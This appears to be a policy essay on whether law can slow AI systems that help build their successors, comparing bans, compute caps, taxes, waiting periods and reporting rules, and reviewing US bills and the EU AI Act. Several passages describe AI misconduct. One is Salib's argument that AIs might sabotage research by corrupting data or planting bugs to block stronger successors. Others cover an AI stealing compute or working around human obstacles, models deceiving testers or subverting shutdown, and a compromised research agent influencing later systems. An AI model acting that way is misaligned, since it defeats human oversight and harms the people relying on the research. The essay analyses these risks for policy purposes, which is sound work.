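# Can Policy Slow AI That Improves AI? Hard Limits, Mild Disincentives and Their Effects

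## How AI is used to build AI, and what the law already touches

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines better than itself, and that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability, would follow. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the head of Anthropic, one of these developers, proposes five principles for legislation, including speed limits against full self-improvement (Amodei, 2026).

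Whether law can slow the use of AI to build AI, and whether a tax or a short wait would achieve anything compared with an outright ban, depends a good deal on who or what does the research, what resources it consumes, and where a regulator could intervene.

### Partial and full self-improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for two different things. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the definitions offered since Good and found that most terms in this literature appear only once. The most useful pair comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who separates a "maximalist" version, where an AI system can design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, where the AI companies become more productive at a compounding rate. In full RSI, which corresponds to the maximalist version, an AI system designs and builds its successor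 with little or no human involvement. In partial RSI, AI speeds up research that people still direct.

Whether RSI has begun depends on how it is defined. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for full RSI, which has not begun. At the end of November 2026, Amodei said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Partial RSI is arguably under way, though this is disputed. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that some observers see the early stages of Good's loop in today's research tools, while others see ordinary tools in a workflow that people run.

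There are many stages between partial and full RSI. Ajeya Cotra, whose terms Cunningham also lists, distinguishes three by asking how output in any sector would change if either the humans or the AI were removed. AI research would reach "adequacy" once AI alone could produce any output at all, even with great difficulty. It would reach "parity" when removing the AI slowed the work more than removing the people did, and "supremacy" when removing the people raised productivity. Anyone drafting a statute has to choose a point on some such scale. A ban on full RSI would not currently prohibit anything a company is known to do, while a ban on partial RSI would cover every programmer at an AI company who accepts a suggestion from a coding assistant.

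### One turn of the software feedback loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI can feed back into its own development: better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. New chip factories take years to build. Bringing new chip technology into existing factories and then producing a useful stock of chips takes many months. The software feedback loop avoids both delays because better algorithms, data and training methods can improve AI on the chips companies already have. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate this loop first, partly for that reason and partly because the work is entirely virtual.

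*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research that follows a model's training into stages, and a model can help with each. Models can propose ideas, such as a change to the training algorithm or a new mix of data, and rank them to help decide which to test. In one early experiment the paper cites, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and they sometimes outperformed human experts.

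The next step is to design the experiment. The model writes and debugs the code, and it may also produce the data, since developers increasingly rely on model-generated examples, known as synthetic data. While the experiment runs, sometimes across many machines, a person or a program has to watch for signs of failure. Large training runs require rules of thumb and repairs during the run, and there is little evidence yet on how well AI does that job. The model then helps to plot the results and find patterns across runs, which suggest further ideas.

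Developers add what works to the recipe for the next model. Training a new state-of-the-art model took about three months when Davidson and colleagues wrote in March 2025, and they treat this as the main delay in the loop. Improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, take much less time. Once ready, the new model takes over coding, data work and experiments from the old one, and if it does them better, one cycle of the loop is complete. Generation time is the time from one system to the successor it helps build.

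In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compares generations of AI models to children and grandchildren. He adds that people may ask each model to refine the standard for what makes the next one "better", so a descendant a few generations later could differ a good deal from the first. Zittrain thinks this shows both how hard the process is to start and how strange its results might be.

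### What the loop uses up

The loop needs computing power, researchers, data and money, which matters mainly because it buys the rest. Good researchers are scarce and expensive. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentioned reports in 2025 of $100 million signing bonuses at Meta, and gave Tom Davidson's guess that there might be fewer than a hundred top people behind the biggest innovations. Data is less of an obstacle than one might expect, at least for automating the research itself, because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need to automate them.

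Researchers need computing power for experiments, and developers can now also use it to run many copies of a model that do research in parallel and around the clock. Computing power can therefore substitute for researchers, up to a point. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital as one sign of this shift.

Training compute and R&D compute are easy to confuse, and a law that treated them as the same would miss much of what it was meant to cover. Training compute is the computing power used in one training run, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. R&D compute is all the computing power a developer uses for research, including experiments, synthetic data and abandoned runs as well as the final run. A company may try a method many times at small scale before a large run, and those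 trials are not counted in the finished model's training compute.

A common estimate is that final training runs take only about a tenth of R&D compute. If so, a ceiling on the size of single runs would not restrict the other nine-tenths, and might even free some chips for experiments. But the evidence for the figure is thin. Outsiders have to infer the split from public sources, and Chan and colleagues cite only one attempt, by Josh You in 2025. They also list the distribution of compute among the things companies and outside groups should start tracking, which suggests that little is known about it now. Still, even if final runs took three-tenths, most R&D compute would go to other work.

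### How much of the work AI does

Some AI developers say that AI writes most of their new code. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's new code by May 2026, a figure the National Law Review cites in an article on AI governance. For Google, Chan and colleagues give a 2026 company figure of 50 percent, compared with the "over 25%" that Transformer reported for 2024.

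Coding is one of several stages of research, and Anthropic has tried to measure Claude's share of the whole process. In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led less than 1 percent of its AI R&D work in February and 26 percent in August. Campbell (2026) reported the result in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Work that Claude "leads" includes work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

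All these figures are self-reported, and it is hard to tell from them how much AI speeds up the work. A model can write long stretches of routine code while people still decide what is worth running. Chan and colleagues warn that better benchmark scores may not raise productivity, because fitting the tools into real work causes friction. They also warn that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering rather than the choice of research ideas.

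Anthropic has let outsiders look more closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with people still in control and AI mostly assisting them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked showing other developers how to go faster. This is a real drawback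 of transparency, but it also gives Anthropic a convenient reason to withhold evidence.

Giving outsiders access can also change the conclusion about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed that threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

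Nothing comparable exists for the industry as a whole. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (RAND, October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that several frontier developers report that AI generates most of their code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They say it is unclear how much AI is accelerating the work. They found no systematic reporting, from developers through to the leading hardware vendors, on the share of research that AI does, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. They offer a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement and policy options meant to hold up across a range of possible trajectories.

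The RAND paper also gives a reason to want such reports even if the loop turns out to be slow. AI research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems.

### Four kinds of lever

A government could ban or cap some part of the loop, make it more expensive, delay it, or require information about it.

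| Lever | Effect on the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid or cap | May not take a step, or may take it only up to a set quantity | A ban on full RSI; a ceiling on R&D compute |
| Raise the price | May take the step but pays more for it | A tax on R&D compute; fines; liability for harm |
| Impose a delay | May take the step, but only later | A waiting period before a new model may help to improve its successors |
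| Require information | Must measure and report what it does | Reports on the share of research that AI leads |

Bans and caps are hard limits. A modest tax or a short delay is a mild disincentive, which makes a step in self-improvement somewhat more expensive or slower without forbidding it. The difference is partly one of size, since a tax that nobody can afford works much like a ban, as does a wait that outlasts the model's usefulness. Waiting periods can vary widely in length. Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days for its own new frontier models, The Straits Times reported, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

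Some proposals fall into more than one category. The National Law Review article suggests that firms require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. Formally, this forbids unapproved steps, but for a company that approves every step it adds little more than paperwork.

Information rules do little to slow research directly, but the other policies depend on them. A tax on AI-led research at Anthropic, for example, would currently have to rely on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published, which would partly address McCandlish's worry about roadmaps. They suggest that reports could cover the distribution of compute, the capital share, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research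 process.

### The laws and the White House accord

Existing laws mostly require AI developers to disclose information and manage risks. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, or face fines. The Act's recitals mention models that train other models as a risk to consider. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its provision most relevant to AI that improves AI requires them to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which is where AI research happens. New York's RAISE Act contains similar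 duties but doesn't take effect until January 2027. None of these three laws bans, caps, taxes or delays the use of AI to build AI. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers, which would need to be checked separately before applying this conclusion to it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, signed by President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The clauses in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commit each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, to have an internal team and an outside evaluator check the controls, and to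 have a board committee oversee both. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could read the duty to monitor models "during training" as covering a model that is helping to build its successor, but the clauses do not limit how much of that work the company may hand over to the model. The signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves. Bills before Congress would go further than the accord. For now, Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic.

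## The case that policy is too weak to matter

Some people doubt that much would change if the law bound every other developer too. Their case draws on several writers, none of whom defends all of it. At its strongest it has five premises:

1. Self-improvement may run faster than legislatures can act.
2. The work is software, so an inspector has little to see.
3. The prize for getting there first exceeds any penalty a government is likely to impose.
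4. If one company or country slows down, its rivals carry on.
5. Once people have left the loop, no human step remains for a law to regulate.

If all this is right, law can do little to slow RSI, and a mild disincentive would do even less than a ban.

Some of the premises could be true while others are false. A government could have plenty of time but nothing to inspect, or it could catch every violation but impose fines that deter nobody. The size of the prize is the easiest premise to illustrate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November. A company with that much at stake could treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business, though governments can set larger ones. The company would also worry that competitors would overtake it while it waited.

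### Where the premise about speed comes from

The worry about speed is older than the AI industry. Alan Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes the passage. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959, and his best-known account of it is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most writers date to 1965.

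Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building a machine far cleverer than people, and building it early, so he did not mean the idea as a reason for restraint. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote him often leave out that condition. He did not say how long each machine would take to design the next, or how much better the next would be, and neither follows from his reasoning. According to organism.earth's collection of his quotes, he guessed that the first one would probably arrive within the twentieth century, which was wrong.

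In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the debate as a question about returns: whether an AI that works on improving itself gains enough ability to keep going. If each improvement makes the next much harder, self-improvement slows to a stop. With somewhat better returns, AI would speed up the whole economy, but gradually enough to give people some chance to react. With very high returns, a single AI could improve quickly by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing access to more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky expected the returns to be high.

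Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Rods covered in cadmium absorbed neutrons and kept the reaction from sustaining itself. Once Fermi had one rod pulled out far enough, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, and his team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The level rose that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived with a delay. If those neutrons had arrived without delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this beforehand, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands AI nearly so well. He adds that an AI pursuing a goal, unlike uranium, might work around whatever obstacle people put in its way. He says that the illustration is not an argument that AI would behave the same way as the reactor.

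In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three speeds of "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a fast takeoff people would have almost no chance to deliberate, and the outcome would depend on preparations they had already made.

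So far the evidence suggests a much gentler acceleration. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80 percent of the recent doubling of pace at Anthropic to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". The doubling could be the start of something faster, but on its own it is poor evidence either way. In his Harvard Gazette interview, Zittrain said that anyone with a firm timetable struck him as "deluded or selling something". He also described an unresolved disagreement about whether today's models can make the conceptual leaps that improvement requires, or mainly match patterns in earlier work.

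The pessimists' argument doesn't depend on a takeoff lasting days, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress happening in a few years, which would force governments to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. A legislature that takes a year or two to pass each law would fall behind at that pace too.

### Koonin on inspection and national interest

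Steven Koonin, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, defends the premises about inspectors and rivals. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers rules on how people use AI, in hiring or medicine for example, workable, but argues that no country can constrain the development of more capable systems worldwide. He doesn't discuss RSI as such.

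Koonin's main comparison is with nuclear weapons. A weapons programme needs enrichment plants, reactors and special materials, which satellites, seismic monitors and air samples can reveal, so the International Atomic Energy Agency has something to inspect. Biological weapons are harder to find, but companies that synthesise DNA can at least screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin sees no equivalent for AI. The chips are sold commercially, researchers publish the methods, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in seconds. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined developer, and that nobody could tell from outside whether a rented cloud cluster was running a 70-billion-parameter model or a weather forecast.

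This argument is more convincing about a capable model than about the whole loop at a frontier developer. Someone might train the model unnoticed, but the loop also takes scarce researchers and enough computing power for a great many experiments. Frontier development is also concentrated in a few companies, which Koonin himself lists as a legitimate concern, so inspectors would know where to start. METR learned a fair amount about Anthropic's research because the company let it in, and a law could require access that is currently voluntary. But Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies would fight over what inspectors could publish.

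Access to companies in one country does not restrain companies in others. Koonin expects states to sign limits and then abandon them when the drawbacks become visible, as he thinks they did with the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements. The temptation would be greater with AI because it brings military as well as economic advantages. Closed states could also quietly ignore limits that democracies openly followed. He doubts that voters would accept restraint for long, since it would mean giving up better cancer diagnostics and faster drug development. He sees a limit to domestic supervision too. Banks submit to examiners because they need charters and access to the central bank, but an AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or release its models openly.

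Some of Koonin's evidence points towards milder policies, although he does not use it that way. He writes that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not", which counts against a hard limit far more than against a small tax or a short wait. He also says that nuclear non-proliferation slowed the spread of weapons without preventing it. Anyone hoping to stop RSI would call a similar result a failure, but it is roughly what someone hoping to slow RSI would want.

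Koonin still recommends some government action. He would require frontier developers in the United States to give a government body confidential documentation of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents. He also wants public money for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned, and narrow international agreements on uses such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons. But he opposes rules that slow Western developers without equally slowing others, and he makes American leadership at the frontier a goal in its own right. His paper does not estimate how much a small delay would reduce the American lead.

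### Before people leave the loop

The premises about speed and missing human steps assume that full RSI has already begun, and in that case they are hard to answer. If an AI system could design, train and test its successor within days, without anyone's approval, a legislature could not respond in time. A waiting period would work only if someone could still make the system wait, and a fine would come only after the successor had been built.

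They apply much less to the period before full RSI. In partial RSI, people still set research priorities, approve large training runs, pay for chips and decide when a new model may start work on the next one. These people work for companies with managers, accounts and offices, all of which a government can regulate. A rule that postponed full RSI would be useful even if it stopped working once full RSI began.

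A law that is already in force does not have to move faster than the research. If a waiting period applied automatically to all new frontier models, Congress would not need to vote each time a developer finished one. Bostrom's account of a fast takeoff supports acting early, since everything in it depends on earlier preparation. Fermi likewise had his control rods in place before the reactor could sustain a reaction. Yudkowsky also thought it possible that government decisions could determine whether one project pulled far ahead or many advanced together, for instance by giving a careful project enough money, computing power and talent to stay in front.

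In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy organisation, reach a similar conclusion about timing. They recommend "low-regret" measures now, meaning ones that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown, and think the right trade-offs may be very different once companies come close to automating research completely. Fist and Khan were responding to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of US frontier companies asked the government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. That is some evidence against the idea that companies will resist any restraint because the prize is so large, although endorsing a letter is easy.

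All this assumes there is enough time left. If full RSI came soon after March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, Congress would have little more than a year to pass a law and bring it into force. Amodei has suggested that models might be able to build their successors even sooner. People may also stop directing the research gradually, with no obvious date on which their control ended. A manager who once chose between experiments might start approving whatever the model suggests, and then stop reading the suggestions. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

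Before full RSI, then, the pessimists have to rely mainly on their arguments about inspection, money and rivals, which are all matters of degree. Inspectors can have more or less access, fines can be large or small, and a rival may be two months or two years behind. A particular policy could easily be too weak, but that doesn't show that every policy would be.

### Whether an AI system would build its own replacement

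Arguments for a runaway process usually assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) disputes this assumption, arguing that a more capable successor would threaten the original system for the same reasons that it would threaten people. His references to an AI's fears and reasons are metaphors for how a system that pursues goals would act.

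Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The two now compete for resources, and the stronger one may dismantle the hardware its maker runs on. They can remain rivals even with the same goal, if each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself. Even if they share a single measure of success, training often teaches a system to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. Salib cites an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When researchers gave it more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. A successor could likewise pick up goals that conflict with the original's, and the original would have no reliable way to check, since nobody yet knows how to read such goals from a model's parameters.

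Salib argues that whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and making sure that a successor shares its goals, which is the alignment problem. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and alignment the hardest. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". A few such systems might cooperate to stop people from building stronger ones, for example by corrupting research data or planting bugs.

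Salib's argument depends on AIs having their way, so it doesn't apply to current research, where people decide to improve AI. Claude may lead a piece of research at Anthropic, but the company decides to train the next model, whatever that might mean for the current one. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves, including by running millions of human-level systems together. He also sets aside AI tools that have no model of their own goals, though people could use them to improve AI and he considers them a serious danger. His argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that an AI acting on its own would start an intelligence explosion, but almost no reason to think that competing companies won't.

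The economist Joshua Gans had earlier reached a similar result with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). In the model, every agent has a level of power and can take everything owned by anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in accumulating power. But this specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and use all the available resources to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. Because the paperclip AI can make some paperclips without the specialist, it never switches the specialist on, and people keep their resources.

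In Gans's model, the paperclip AI still switches on research AIs, because they gather no power and it can withhold resources from them. Gans has in mind research into better production, but the same reasoning would allow research into better AI, which is what the software feedback loop consists of, as long as the research AIs gained no power from it. His result also fails if an AI can improve itself directly, without creating a separate agent, while keeping its original goals. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether that is possible. Salib considers these assumptions too strong and tries to make his own case without them.

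### Ball's objection to broad limits

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, has a different objection, which would apply even if a policy worked as intended. Writing in a personal capacity in November 2026, he argued that broad rules against RSI would mostly affect ordinary and useful research. OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Ball distinguishes weak from strong recursion, which for AI correspond to partial and full RSI. He considers weak recursion ordinary in the history of technology, such as when railways carried the materials for more railways. As far as he knows, strong recursion has never happened. Ball reads METR's study of Anthropic as good evidence of partial RSI and sees almost no evidence of full RSI. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people still usually specify them.

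He thinks partial RSI could raise AI capabilities faster than ever before over the next year or so, with greater risks in areas such as chemicals and cryptography. But the same abilities could bring new materials and medicines, and developers already use AI to monitor other AI systems, protect their networks and study alignment. He argues that making AI safe might become impossible without AI as a tool. He supports outside evaluators inside the largest companies, disclosure of worrying incidents, and audits. He also supports laws worldwide that keep people in actual control of AI development. Supporting such laws would make little sense if he thought law could not affect the move to full RSI.

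His point about safety research has support from people who do it. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the leading developers expect to hand much of this work to AI because they fear that human researchers will not keep up. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks it would be much easier to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher as good as today's human ones than to align superhuman systems directly. This reasoning is somewhat circular, however. Safety researchers need AI to keep up largely because other researchers are using it to make models more capable so quickly. If that work slowed down, safety researchers would need less help.

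Ball's objection is strongest against a ban on partial RSI. A small tax or a short wait would leave partial RSI legal, and a government could exempt safety research from either. But the exemption would be hard to write because, as Ball points out, research on alignment and interpretability can also make models more capable. A company facing the tax would also have an incentive to describe as much of its work as possible as safety research.

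## The case for hard limits

People who want hard limits agree with the pessimists that the potential rewards are enormous and that self-improvement could accelerate out of control. They conclude that a government has to forbid some part of it. When Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill against artificial superintelligence in September 2026, he compared the industry to drivers racing towards a cliff, who "don't just ease up on the gas pedal", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

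### Caps and prices

The case for hard limits rests on the possibility that AI research could cause harm suddenly. Losing control of an AI system might do little visible harm below some level of capability and cause a catastrophe above it. If damage instead rose steadily with the amount of research, a government could tax the research and accept the remaining harm. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero (2026) applies a rule from the economics of pollution that caps suit harms that jump at some threshold and taxes suit harms that rise smoothly. He puts misalignment in the first group and unemployment in the second. Calero is unsure whether anyone should slow AI down at all, but asks which methods would work if it became necessary.

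A government that sets a cap still has to guess where the jump will occur. Calero therefore proposes limiting how fast capabilities grow, so that tests can detect a dangerous ability soon after it appears.

Another reason to prefer a cap is that a company can pay a tax and carry on. Suppose an hour on a research chip costs $2 and a tax adds $1. The company will skip any experiment worth less than $3 an hour. If a better model doubles the value of experiments, one that was worth $2 an hour is worth $4, so the company runs it and pays the tax. Under a cap, the company could replace worse experiments with better ones, but it couldn't use more computing power. In a self-reinforcing process, each generation of models may raise the value of the next round of research, so a fixed tax would matter less and less.

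Calero sees some merit in this because it releases pressure gradually, but he accepts that its slowing effect weakens over time. He also notes that the companies willing to pay most may be doing the riskiest work, such as building software feedback loops. The most valuable use of a chip may be the one the government wants to restrain. If so, it is a drawback that the most valuable activities survive a tax, though economists usually count this as an advantage.

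A cap also requires the regulator to know less than a tax does. A government that wants no training run above 10²⁷ FLOP can forbid larger runs. To get the same result from a tax, it would need to know how much every company was willing to pay. However, the cost of a cap is uncertain. Calero concedes that too tight a cap could devastate the industry, and that a loose one would do little until companies reached it.

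### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their bill on 3 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

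The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence, but its sponsors have changed their definition of it. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity.

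The difference between matching and exceeding people could decide whether the ban applies to models that already exist. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the first announcement. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra might be artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person. If he was right, the first definition would probably have covered Astra, but the second would have covered it only if it could also disempower humanity.

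A separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" matters more for RSI. These include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the sponsors' press release, he described the forbidden capacity as AI developing new AI "instead of humans", which suggests full RSI. But an AI agent that rewrites the software around it arguably modifies its own functions, and researchers have observed current models deceiving people in tests. A court that read the list broadly could therefore apply it to most frontier models.

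The bill would also pause advanced development. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the terms of the House version:

- The pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust that threshold every year.
- Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased.
- The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

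The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that, so the pause would apply to almost every frontier model. Read literally, the ban on modifying a covered system would also stop a developer from fixing a dangerous fault in a model already on sale. The length of the pause would depend on appointments and budgets as well as on safety, since the department would need staff to finish its rules.

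After the pause, a developer would have to submit a plan before starting work on an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other people could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. A company can't treat dissolution as a routine business expense, so this penalty removes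 one of the pessimists' objections, provided that prosecutors and juries would impose it.

Small experiments are a possible gap. The threshold applies to each system separately, so it would not stop a company from running thousands of experiments on models below 10²⁵ operations and saving the results for after the pause. Whether the company could use an existing model for that research would depend on how the department and the courts interpret the ban on precursor characteristics.

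### The Human Control Over AI Act

Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, has planned a bill aimed more directly at self-improvement. CNBC saw a summary of the bill in late September, and *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) described its contents. Khanna had not introduced the bill by then.

The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The bill would therefore begin as a prohibition and later become a licensing system whose strictness would depend on the agency.

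The same agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models and regulate the advanced chips developers use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. This would partly answer Koonin's objection that an inspector has nothing to see, at least for American companies that obeyed the law. The agency would also set standards for isolated test environments and switches that shut a model down.

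Khanna would hold employees liable as well as their companies. Staff who disabled safeguards, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. An engineer under pressure to finish a training run would then have a personal reason not to switch off the logs. Developers would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

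### Calero's cap on research computing power

Both bills restrict particular systems, whereas Calero would limit the total research a company can do. He proposes a yearly cap on each company's R&D compute, with a progressive tax just below it and a separate cap on single training runs.

He targets R&D compute because most algorithmic progress happens in the experiments that companies run before a final training run. He relies on the same thinly supported estimate that final runs take only about a tenth of the total. He thinks a limit on R&D compute would come closest to a brake on progress. Whether scarce compute slows research that much is disputed.

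A cap on R&D compute alone would leave a large loophole. Suppose a company used 10²⁸ FLOP for research in one year, including 10²⁷ for its final run, and the government then halved its total to 5 × 10²⁷. The company could drop its experiments and put the whole allowance into one run five times as large as the last. Calero's cap on single runs is meant to prevent this. It would also take effect sooner than a cap on R&D compute, because cutting experiments now would mostly weaken algorithms in later years.

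The regulator would raise a company's cap on R&D compute if it approved the company's safety case, a structured argument that the company can manage the risks of faster progress. Developers would then have a commercial reason to spend money on safety, but also to tailor their safety cases to what the regulator likes. Calero does not say how a regulator would tell a sound safety case from one that is merely persuasive.

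Calero's system depends on accounting, and he acknowledges that companies might cheat. A company could split itself into several entities, each with its own cap, so the regulator would have to add up the use of related companies. It could also label research as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model for customers. As a rough check, Calero suggests subtracting the computing power a company uses for inference from the total it owns, but this works only if the company reports its inference use honestly. The cap on single training runs also helps, because a huge run is harder to pass off as customer traffic.

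Relabelling would become easier as AI did more of the research. A model that designs and analyses experiments is running inference, and its chip activity may look much like that of a model writing code for a customer. Calero's rule covers this case because it counts any computing power that the company controls and whose output benefits its R&D, but enforcing it would require finding out what the output was for. An auditor could probably do that with access to internal records, but would learn little from electricity bills or chip counts.

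Other cases are hard even for an honest company. A model might produce synthetic data that is useful both for a product and for training the next model. Calero would count operations across all research, including failed runs, because companies could more easily manipulate measures of spending or hours of chip use. He accepts that caps on individual companies would restrain only the leaders, allowing followers to catch up, and that published research would still help everyone. That might call for a cap on the whole field, which would be much harder to administer.

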